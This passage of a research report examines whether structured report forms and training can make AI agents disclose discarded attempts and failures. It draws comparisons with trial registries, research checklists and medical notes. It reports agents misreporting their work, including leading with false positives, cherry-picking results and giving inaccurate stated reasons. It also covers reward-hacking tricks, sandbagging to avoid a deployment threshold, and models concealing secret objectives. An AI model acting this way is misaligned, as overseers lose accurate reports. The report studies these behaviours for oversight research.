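
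The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst, with the training, validation and test scores all giving the same order. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
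|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used older models, and the fault lay partly in software that showed them the test scores at the wrong time, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The second half of the study is more relevant to forms. Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 projects, half of them with this kind of selection, and asked it to identify that half. From the paper alone, it was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, and caught 32% of the real cases. With the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time and caught 67%, with about as many false alarms as before. Across all four kinds of flaw in the study, adding the logs and code raised accuracy from 51% to 74%.

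Newer agents disclose far more, but often not where a reader would look first. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents 100 simulated datasets from an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on anything. The agents had to report "one compelling, defensible finding", explain their choice and discuss the alternatives they had considered. The last two instructions amount to a loose version of the mandated field.

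| Agent | Led with a false positive | Median number of tests it counted | Corrected for them somewhere | Gave the corrected figure in the opening | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

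The last four columns cover only the reports that led with a false positive. Three of the four agents nearly always counted their tests and corrected for them, but still led with the uncorrected result. The Claude models more often disclosed the problem in the opening. Sonnet stated there that the finding did not hold up in 65% of these reports, and Opus did so in 54%. A reviewer who read only the opening of one of these reports from a GPT model would usually have seen a false finding and no specific reason to doubt it. A form could require the number of attempts next to the main result, though this experiment didn't test that.

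Agents scored on a benchmark can be less forthcoming about discarded attempts. In InnovationEval, an evaluation described in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Once the evaluator removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement was left.

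However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the raw logs and code behind two agent-written papers showed agents starting from more marketable claims and dropping them in favour of negative results. This was the opposite of what 7 of 11 survey respondents expected, which was that the agents would cherry-pick results or search for significant ones. Two papers are limited evidence, but they suggest that agents don't automatically select favourable results. Asking for a compelling finding, as Gunsilius and colleagues did, probably encourages them to.

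### How far a count can replace the story

Like a file count, a number of attempts leaves little room for vague wording, but it has limits even when it is correct.

Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol survey data on fast-food restaurants from before and after a minimum-wage increase. The agent counted 26 analyses and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the result was no longer significant. The researchers then shuffled the restaurants' state labels and ran the agent 200 more times. Its counts ranged from 12 to 1,252, although half were between 24 and 36. The size of the correction therefore depends partly on how many analyses the agent happens to run.

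A correct count of attempts can also be too low to use in a statistical correction. Suppose an agent sees in a chart that teenagers seem to have lost jobs, and runs a single test on teenagers. It can truthfully report one attempt. But it would have tested adults if the chart had shown a drop among them, so its choice of test still depended on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that a valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on other data, and no agent can list those from a single run.

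A count of attempts also doesn't show which alternatives the agent tried. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had each agent fit 100 statistical models and report one. Agents instructed to hold opposing views on immigration tended to reach opposing conclusions from the same data. Across this and three other topics, 86% of the final reports passed a review for major errors. Some of the disagreement came from which model the agents chose to report, but some came from the kinds of model they had tried, which a truthful "1 of 100" would not reveal. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with newer AI models, the effect of the assigned views disappeared, so the original result is better evidence of what a count can leave out than of how agents behave now.

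An agent that makes many attempts can also credit a result to the wrong one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers in 18 agent-written papers. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. In a similar case in *RIDAR* (2026), an agent tested the stability of a combination of image-recognition models, then changed the combination and didn't repeat the test, but its report described the final version as validated. A total number of attempts would not have exposed this, but a list of which attempt produced each result could have.

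### Options the agent tried and options it only considered

In the invented run, the time-zone fix left edits and failing tests in the transcript. The new date library left some edits but no test result. Suppose the agent had also considered changing how the database stores dates but never started the work. That option might leave no trace in the transcript, especially since some vendors release only summaries of a model's reasoning. If the form requires a discarded alternative, the agent could report this one truthfully or invent one to fill the field, and the two entries would look the same.

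*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes recording an agent's reasons as it works. Its Agent Execution Record has three reasoning fields for every step. "Intent" is why the agent chose the action, "observation" is what it concluded from the result, and "inference" is how that conclusion changes its strategy. The final verdict lists rejected alternatives, each with a reason and the number of the step that ruled it out. Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct these reasons afterwards, because an agent may make identical tool calls in two runs for different reasons.

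They also warn that the agent fills in these fields itself, so it may rationalize after the fact or produce "plausible-sounding but vacuous" entries, which they call format gaming. Their design includes independent logs of which tools ran and with what inputs, but they acknowledge that these logs can't verify the reasoning. They were still planning their tests of whether the entries are faithful.

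One entry in their worked example cites weak evidence. An agent investigates failed connections to a database and concludes that one server ran out of memory. It rejects a network partition, a break that stops parts of a network from reaching each other, giving the reason "All nodes reachable" and pointing to step 1. But in step 1 the agent only looked up the database's name and received three addresses, which doesn't show that the servers at those addresses were reachable. Step 2, in which the agent queried all three servers, would have been better evidence. The pointer is useful because it lets a reader discover this, but a program that only checked whether step 1 existed would have accepted the entry.

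### Can a reviewer test a stated reason?

If an agent reports that it dropped a time-zone fix because the fix broke existing tests, a reviewer can reapply the fix and rerun the tests. This shows whether the fix breaks the tests, but not whether the agent dropped it for that reason. If the agent never tried an option, such as a database change it dismissed as too slow, someone would have to implement the change before a reviewer could test the stated reason.

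To test an agent's actual reason for choosing an analysis, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the choice changes too. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and rerun it on random parts of the data. The analysis it originally chose gives a result at least as strong as before on some parts and a weaker one on others. If the agent picks that analysis more often when the result is strong, the results are influencing its choice, regardless of the reason it wrote down.

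In one run on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna described its extra analyses as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but later chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. In reruns, it picked the same analysis 79 times out of 500 when the result was strong and 32 times out of 500 when it was weaker, so its description was a poor account of how it worked. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working on the minimum-wage data, declined to lead with its most striking result because it had looked at about 30 results. It made the same choice in 90.2% of reruns with the strong result and 90.4% of those with the weaker one, which supports its explanation.

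The reruns can also replace the agent's count. The researchers multiply the p-value by a factor based on how much more often the agent picks the analysis when it looks strong. For GPT-6-Luna, this cut the share of false positives on the simulated data from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns per dataset, far too many for a routine report. A developer could more plausibly use reruns to check whether a model's stated reasons are generally worth reading.

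### Evidence that drops out of the conclusion

Agents that summarize documents also discard material, mainly findings that complicate the conclusion. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim "smoothed" when some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole warrants something weaker or narrower. In the study, one AI agent searched a report's cited documents for support, another searched for exceptions and counter-evidence, and a model then scored each main claim from 1 to 5.

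For each of the seven systems, on each of the four sets of questions, at least 22% of claims scored 3 or more, the researchers' threshold for "materially smoothed". The share was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and at least 85% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the flags in a sample.

A field for contrary evidence may not be enough, because the agents often had not read the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts.

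Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| Materially smoothed claims | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Instructions alone noticeably helped Sonnet but barely helped Luna, while the combination more than halved the problem for both. A required field is more like an instruction than a document, so by itself it would probably recover only some of the missing qualifications.

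## What happened when medicine and science made report forms compulsory?

Compulsory forms brought out missing information when they required figures and someone reviewed the entries. They changed little when authors only had to confirm that the information was somewhere in the document and nobody checked. In hospitals whose payments depended partly on what doctors wrote down, doctors used the forms to record many examinations that observers never saw.

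### The same trials in a registry and in a journal

A 2007 US law requires researchers to post the results of many drug and device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of finishing. The results go into standard tables with no discussion or conclusions. A journal article on the same trial gives researchers much more freedom over what to include, so comparing the two gives some idea of how fixed fields affect what gets reported.

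Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, compared the registry and journal accounts of 202 drug trials. They called an account complete on a topic if it gave the figures needed to combine the trial with similar ones.

| Topic | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who entered, dropped out and were analysed | 64% | 48% |
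| Main result | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

Adverse events are harmful things that happen to patients during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. Serious ones include deaths and hospital stays. An article about a trial can leave out adverse events without stating anything false, much as an agent's report can leave out the files it didn't read. In the registry, researchers whose patients had no serious events enter a zero. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* covers 92 knee replacement trials, and in 37 of them the registry recorded zero patients with serious adverse events while the article gave no number. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* describes a similar pattern in COVID-19 drug trials, where 21 registry entries reported zero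 deaths but only 12 articles did.

These researchers didn't report even good news in their articles, although unravelling depends on it. The required field removed that problem.

Other articles left out serious adverse events. Across eight trials of psychotherapy assisted by the drug MDMA, *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* lists 13 serious adverse events in the registry and 9 in the articles, and one of the missing four was suicidal behaviour. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, 14 of 45 articles omitted at least one serious event that was in the registry. The number of patients with serious events differed between the registry and the article in 21 of those trials, but the article had the higher number in 9 of the 21.

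Registry entries also often omitted facts that people filling in the tables apparently weren't asked for. Only 1% of the entries that Riveros and colleagues examined gave the number of people assessed for eligibility, compared with 65% of the articles.

For adverse events that aren't serious, the registry's default is to list those that affected more than 5% of patients. Only 26 of the 202 entries gave details of every adverse event, and 174 of the other 176 listed just the common ones. Riveros and colleagues count this as a weakness, since a rare side effect can matter a great deal. It is still better than the selection in 29 of the articles, which listed only the events whose frequency differed significantly between treatment groups. No registry entry did that, and a reader who knows about the 5% cutoff at least knows what kind of event is missing.

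It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fields themselves, because the registry's staff review each submission before posting it and can ask for corrections. A completed field can also be wrong. *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* compares registry entries on cancer drugs with the much longer reports that companies submit to the European regulator. The number of patients with serious adverse events differed between the two sources in 15 of 32 trials. Some differences may have innocent explanations, such as different follow-up periods, but at least one of the two figures would still mislead a reader who took it as the final count.

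A compulsory form doesn't help if people don't submit it. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found no registry results for 96 of 300 finished trials that should have had them.

### A checklist that nobody compared with the manuscript

The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups and which animals they excluded. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting hardly improved. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requiring a checklist would improve it more.

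The trial used 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2015. The journal handled a random half as usual. For the other half, it emailed the authors that their manuscript could not advance until they completed an ARRIVE checklist, listing the page where they addressed each item. The journal still let a manuscript through if its authors ignored a second request, which happened with 31 of the accepted manuscripts. Trained assessors who didn't know which group a manuscript was in then scored the 672 accepted manuscripts on 38 items.

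No manuscript in either group met every item. The median manuscript met 39.5% of the relevant items with the checklist and 36.8% without it.

| Manuscripts that reported | Usual handling | Checklist required |
|---|---|---|
| Husbandry, such as light cycle, temperature and food | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether they assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether assessors knew which treatment an animal had received | 18.8% | 19.2% |
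| Animals or data they excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| How they chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |

Husbandry was the only one of the 38 items with a statistically significant improvement. The figures on random assignment look promising, but the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance or test it formally. Reporting of exclusions, the item closest to an agent's omissions, barely changed.

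Hair and colleagues think the main reason is that nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. By contrast, they note that reporting improved at ten Nature journals after those journals made a different checklist mandatory. They also cite earlier evidence that checking compliance during peer review helps. Their assessors disagreed a lot on some items, which could have hidden small improvements.

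Timing may also have mattered, because researchers received the checklist after they had finished their experiments. They could easily add a sentence about the temperature of the animal house, but if they had never calculated how many animals they needed, they could only admit it, skip the item or make up a calculation. The study didn't test this explanation, though it fits the pattern of the results.

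### Examinations that observers did not see

In 1995, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began tying payments to what doctors documented. Emergency doctors' notes therefore include long standard sections. One section, the review of systems, records symptoms the doctor asked about in up to 14 parts of the body, such as the heart or the digestive system, and another records the physical examination. Electronic records software makes both easy to fill by inserting ready-made text.

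For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) sent observers with audio recorders to follow nine licensed trainee doctors through 180 patient visits. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time. The researchers resolved ambiguous symptoms in the doctors' favour.

| Entries in the notes | Body systems recorded | Confirmed by observers or recordings |
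|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms, all entries | 1,961 | 755 (38.5%) |
| Questions about symptoms, systems recorded directly | 1,304 | 707 (54.2%) |
| Physical examination, verifiable entries | 1,429 | 760 (53.2%) |

The gap between the first two rows comes from one phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, and the researchers took this as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. By subtraction, the phrase added 657 systems, of which only 48 (7%) were confirmed. It made the record look far more thorough, but there is no sign that doctors who used it were less thorough than the others. They had asked about a median of five systems, compared with four in the notes that recorded systems directly.

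The unsupported entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 recorded abdominal or genital examinations had no support, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat. The doctors seem to have examined the relevant parts and recorded findings for the others without examining them. That limits the harm to the patient at that visit, but a later doctor who reads "throat normal" in such a note learns almost nothing about the throat.

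Some of the examinations that the observers didn't see may have taken place, since most of the observers were students and could have overlooked a quick check. Berdahl and colleagues could not separate the effect of ready-made text from the effects of payment rules or time pressure, so the study doesn't prove that defaults caused the false entries. Templates are not necessarily the problem, since *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department*, a review of attempts to improve such notes, includes them among the promising methods, alongside audits with feedback.

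In about 16% of the recorded examinations, the doctor wrote only findings that no observer could have confirmed, such as "respirations unlabored". An agent that writes "reviewed the code thoroughly" is also making a claim that an observer could not confirm.

### Yes-or-no checklists at computer science conferences

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with each paper they submitted. They answered yes, no or not applicable to each item, such as whether the paper came with code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 40% of authors said they had provided code. At least one peer reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some of the other claims may have been true, because a reviewer can miss a link, but code is one of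 the easiest items on the list to check.

Later, Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, compared 119 "yes" answers from 15 NeurIPS papers with the papers themselves and found that about one in seven was wrong. That is a much better record than the doctors', but still poor given that the authors could have checked their answers against their own papers.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), the largest study, covers 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Researchers had to complete a form before they could submit, and 8.2% of submissions had the same answer for every item, usually "yes". Those who gave uniform answers probably wanted to get past the form. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and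 colleagues take this as a sign that peer reviewers judged the papers rather than the answers on the form.

Many authors admitted gaps. For a quarter of submissions, they answered "no" when asked whether the data could be downloaded. For 650 submissions with new data, they answered "no" when asked whether the paper described how they had collected it. The form required them only to answer, not to fix the problem, but peer reviewers could now see the gap in the answers instead of having to notice it themselves. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of papers whose authors provided neither their new data nor a description of how they collected it, compared with 39.4% of all papers.

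Admitting a gap can still feel risky. Under its current rules, reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and authors must justify every answer in a sentence or two. In its guidance on reproducibility, reproduced in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), the conference warns that a "no" there "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". Authors who can't honestly answer yes therefore have a reason to interpret the question generously.

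Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable for them. The language-processing conference EMNLP did this in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of the published checklists in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* In the main track, 15.5% contained contradictory answers. For example, some authors said they had not used or created any data, code or models, then said they had documented them. Authors who answered "no" to a detailed question were supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of these explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer.

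That last figure is a rough measure of effort, because one of the paper's own sample explanations is clear in eight words. The study also has no comparable checklists from before answers were made public, so it can't show whether making them public helped. It does show that authors still submitted forms with errors that simple software could have caught, even though their answers would be public.

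To answer "yes", authors had to cite the section of the paper where they addressed the question. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors answered a question about potential risks by citing sections that discussed only technical limitations. Readers could use the citation to find the section, but an author could meet the form's requirement without answering the question.

### What separates the forms that worked

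*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who made up their results could complete it as easily as anyone else. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a checklist, used at a recent conference, that is harder to complete with made-up results. For every table and figure of experimental results, authors gave the command to produce the result, the expected output and how far the output could reasonably differ, and stated whether the result was fully, partly or not reproducible. An AI agent then ran what it could, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors.

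The agent checked 133 results from 36 papers, and 85 checks did not succeed. In 68 of those 85, the agent judged that the authors had nothing to clarify or repair, given the limits they had declared. The human reviewers raised 20 problems, including missing code and discrepancies with the paper, and closed all of them after the authors responded, though full reproduction remained unverified in some cases. Papers with an unresolved problem could not appear in the proceedings, so falsely claiming "fully reproducible" could keep a paper out, while honestly answering "partly" with a good reason usually didn't.

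| Form | What it asked for | Who checked the entries | Defaults | Who bore the cost of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registry | Figures | Registry staff, before posting | 5% cutoff for non-serious events | Patients and doctors who relied on it; the researchers, if staff or others noticed |
| ARRIVE checklist | A page number | Nobody | None described | Readers |
| Emergency notes | Findings | Nobody, routinely | Ready-made text | Insurers, and patients if the examination mattered |
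| NeurIPS and EMNLP checklists | Yes or no, later with a reason or section | Peer reviewers, if they chose to | None described | Readers; authors only if a peer reviewer noticed |
| Checklist described by Dong and colleagues | Commands, expected outputs and limits | An AI agent and human reviewers | None described | Authors |

Asking for data helps partly because a figure is easier to disprove than an assurance. A single death would disprove "0 deaths", but "we reported adverse events" can be true of almost any article.

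But the emergency notes suggest that asking for specifics is not enough. "Lungs clear" is a specific, observable finding, yet it was easy to enter without an examination, because most readers expect a normal result and nobody was going to compare the note with the visit. A count of adverse events at least requires someone to look up a number.

These cases don't show whether the data or the checking matters more, because no study varied one while keeping the other fixed. The registry and the conference described by Dong and colleagues had both, and the ARRIVE trial had neither. What the checker looks at also matters. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, built an AI tool that compared NeurIPS checklists with papers. They found that the tool became much more lenient when another AI rewrote the authors' justifications,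 even though the papers had not changed.

Defaults need care in a form for agents. If a "failed" field starts as "none", an agent that ignores the field is claiming success. Starting it as "not checked" makes that agent's work look worse than it was, but the reviewer at least knows to ask. It is better still to start with an empty field and have software reject the form if it stays empty, because then every entry comes from the agent. The registry's cutoff suggests another kind of default, a rule about which items to list. For example, a form that asked only for failures that affected the final result would be shorter, but the reviewer would have to know the rule.

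### How far agents resemble authors and doctors

A researcher named on a paper could carry a reputation for false entries for years. An agent has no career to protect, and although the company that sells it has a reputation, one false report among millions is unlikely to harm it much. If named researchers submit contradictory checklists even when anyone can read them, public scrutiny alone probably won't keep an agent's entries accurate.

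The law also treats agents differently from doctors and companies. A doctor who records an examination that never happened can face professional and legal consequences, and a company can be penalized for what it tells a regulator. An agent can't be sued or lose a professional license, so any liability for a false entry falls on the people or companies that built or used it. But an agent gets no bonus for a longer note, and any habit of padding its reports would have to come from its training or instructions.

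In other respects, agents' forms should be easier to enforce. A program can block an agent from finishing until it completes the form, whereas nearly a third of the overdue trials had no results in the registry. Checking also takes far less work. Berdahl and colleagues needed 12 observers and about a year to collect data, and 3 of the original 12 doctors withdrew their data after learning the study's purpose. An agent's transcript already provides the record that the observers had to make, at least for checking claims as definite as a file count.

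Researchers in the ARRIVE trial learned of the checklist after their experiments were over, but an agent can be given the form before it starts work. It can then open any files it would otherwise have to list as unopened, which would help the user more than an honest list of them.

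## Can a model be trained to fill in the form honestly?

Training can make a model more likely to admit failures it recognizes, at least when the developer requests and rewards the admission separately. There is much less evidence that training makes an agent's ordinary report more honest. An agent has no reputation to lose, but its developer decides what training rewards, and researchers have tried to reward or teach honest self-reports directly.

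### Confessions as a report format

OpenAI has come closest to training a model on a mandated format. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second output, called a confession, which the model writes after its answer. The model first lists the objectives a good answer should have met and analyses whether its own answer met each one, then names any uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls.

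The model writes the list of objectives itself, which is the main difference from a form with fixed fields. In the invented run, the agent might list "correct the dates in all 40 files" and then have to report that it never opened nine of them. It might instead list only "make the tests pass" and report full compliance.

A judge model scores the confession only for honesty. An admission doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so Barak and colleagues compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and keep the reward it got by misbehaving. The ML Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that in the experiment, OpenAI used this procedure in 25% of GPT-5's training. The judge doesn't need an answer key, so a developer can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special honesty tests.

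### Why honesty might earn more

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers could presumably learn to fool the judge of its confessions too. Barak and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the reward for confessions.

In one example, a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. The model then has to confess or deny it. Suppose the judge accepts a false denial half the time. An honest admission is easier to get accepted, because the model can show how the trick works and the judge has only that one thing to check. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time (the table assumes 90%), admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

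| What the model does | Chance of reward for the answer | Chance of reward for the confession |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt, honest confession | 10% | 90% |
| Trick, then denial | 50% | 50% |
| Trick, then admission | 50% | 90% |

The model does best by cheating and then admitting it. Confessions are therefore a way to find misbehaviour rather than prevent it, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge.

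The two rewards have to stay separate. With the same numbers, if each reward is worth one point and an admission cancels the reward for the answer, the trick earns 0.9 points on average when the model admits it and 1.0 when the model denies it, so the model would learn to deny it. A developer who used confessions to decide which answers to punish would create this problem.

The argument also assumes that the judge believes true admissions more often than false denials. The 50% isn't important in itself. If a judge accepted 95% of polished denials and 90% of admissions, training would favour denial. This could happen, since the judges in Advani's experiments rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success. A judge with access to the transcript would be harder to fool about something like a file count.

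The model must also detect its failure before it can report it. Barak and colleagues find that dishonest or mistaken confessions are more common when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. If an agent never compares the files it opened with the files in the folder, it won't detect that it skipped some, so it won't report the omission.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar trade-off in small models, though not with confessions. A model that examined a short program earned a guaranteed reward for calling it correct, since nobody checked that claim, but earned a reward for calling it buggy only if it supplied an input that made the program fail. Honest reports of bugs should persist if they earn more on average than the guaranteed reward. Across seven setups, which also included logic and arithmetic problems, honesty never ended below 20% in any run that met this condition.

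Much larger rewards for the honest report caused a different problem. When the average reward for reporting a bug in a faulty program was three times the guaranteed reward, two models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. A judge that rewarded admissions too generously might similarly teach an agent to fill its "failed" field with failures that never happened.

Having a program check the evidence also mattered. Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine pairs of runs below the threshold. In one run of each pair, a program checked the model's evidence, and in the other the model received rewards at random, at a rate equal to its initial success rate. Honesty survived in five of the checked runs and in none of the random ones, because the checked models got better at proving their claims. In the logic runs where honesty collapsed, a simple classifier could still tell true cases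 from false ones using the model's internal activity, so the models could still make the distinction but had stopped reporting it.

### Admitting to a trick that fooled the judge

OpenAI tested its argument by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, the user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right.

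As the model learned such tricks, the judge got worse at noticing answers that broke the word limits. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, yet the confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In its confession for the chef example, the model marked the word-count objective as failed and pointed out that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words. A judge can probably check one sentence even if it can't reliably count the words in a whole letter.

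This is good evidence that a model can learn to cheat on a task and still learn to admit it. However, Barak and colleagues don't report a comparison run in which the model learned the trick without confession training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding confessions. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the user stated the requirement as a number, and the model could hardly leave that off the list of objectives.

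### What changed after training

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions from before and after training, using test situations unlike those the training had covered. Each test had its own definition of bad behaviour, and a separate judge sorted the confessions into five groups.

| What the model wrote about the bad behaviour | Good confession if it happened? | Good confession if it didn't? |
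|---|---|---|
| It happened and caused an objective to fail | Yes | No |
| It happened, but no objective failed because of it | No | No |
| Unsure whether it happened | No | No |
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| It didn't happen | No | Yes |

Training made the model more likely to report a failed objective, instead of reporting uncertainty, when it had behaved badly. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model's output usually reported the good behavior or didn't mention the matter.

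The second row's strict standard is sensible, because a model that mentions an ignored instruction under "uncertainties" while marking every objective as met has disclosed the fact but not that it matters. The fourth row is harder for a reviewer to interpret. A confession that doesn't mention the behaviour is good in one case and bad in the other, and the reviewer can't tell which. A fixed field for file coverage would at least remove that ambiguity for unread files.

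On one test, confessions appeared to get worse after training, with fewer falling into the top row. In this test, the model read that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to underperform deliberately (sandbag). Barak and colleagues read the transcripts and found that most of the missed cases were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit.

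That is better than denial, but a safety reviewer most needs the missing reason, because without it deliberate underperformance looks like a lack of ability.

### More honest or more thorough?

The ML Safety Newsletter describes the results more strongly, saying that GPT-5 became "much more likely to confess misbehavior than default". But its chart, according to the caption, compares admissions in the model's main answer with admissions in its confession. That comparison mostly shows the value of asking about misbehavior, and adding that question to a mandated format requires no training.

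The newsletter also reports that in every observed case where GPT-5 failed to report a violation, it was confused rather than trying to hide something. This is reassuring about GPT-5, but it makes the effect of training harder to interpret. If the model rarely tried to hide anything in its confessions even before training, there was little dishonesty to remove, and training may just have made it better at checking its answer against each instruction.

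Thoroughness helps a user who needs to know about nine unopened files just as much as candor does. The distinction matters for a future model that has a reason to conceal something, because practice at careful checking might not make it candid. A convincing test must start with a model that reports dishonestly before the training. Anthropic took that approach in November 2025, when it evaluated honesty techniques on a range of deliberately dishonest models.

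### Confessions compared with the model's reasoning

Developers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought or both, and measured how well it detected properties of the original model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, but in some the confession improved detection.

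They call this an initial attempt, and the tests were poorly suited to confessions. Many measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which a model might not see as something it should confess. Confessions worked even for models that wrote no chain of thought, so they could remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

Barak and colleagues warn that confessions, because of their rigid structure, may miss "unknown-unknowns" that a chain of thought would reveal. Even a model trained to answer every question honestly might leave out what nobody thought to ask. If the agent in the invented run had changed the time setting, the change would probably appear in its reasoning but might not appear in its confession, because no objective covered it.

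Scoring confessions for honesty may not help prevent omissions. Anthropic points out on its Alignment Science blog that lie detectors score only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. A judge that checked confessions only for false statements would have the same weakness, and would give full marks to a short, true but badly incomplete confession.

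### Teaching a model to admit its mistakes

Researchers can give a model examples of honesty to imitate, rather than reward it for honest confessions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gives a wrong answer. It is then asked whether its answer was true, and always replies honestly.

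Li and colleagues tested the trained model on much longer tasks with a secret objective. As a tutor, for example, it had to get the user to reveal an email address and keep this objective confidential. When asked about a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it and almost never claimed one that didn't exist. Training raised the F1 score, which is 1 when a model admits every objective and makes no false admissions, from 0 to 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

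This is a large effect from a small and simple dataset, and the original model was lying. But the trained model described its instructions, whether or not it had carried them out, and a reviewer of an agent's work needs an account of what the agent did. The objectives also came from the prompt, so the results may not apply to goals a model picks up in training.

The wording and order of the questions also mattered. The model revealed most when Li and colleagues began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. Without that first question, its answers were more often denials or refusals. Asking directly about a hidden objective worked better than asking whether it had done anything harmful. A form might therefore work better if the agent first has to state whether any files remain unopened, and only then which ones and why.

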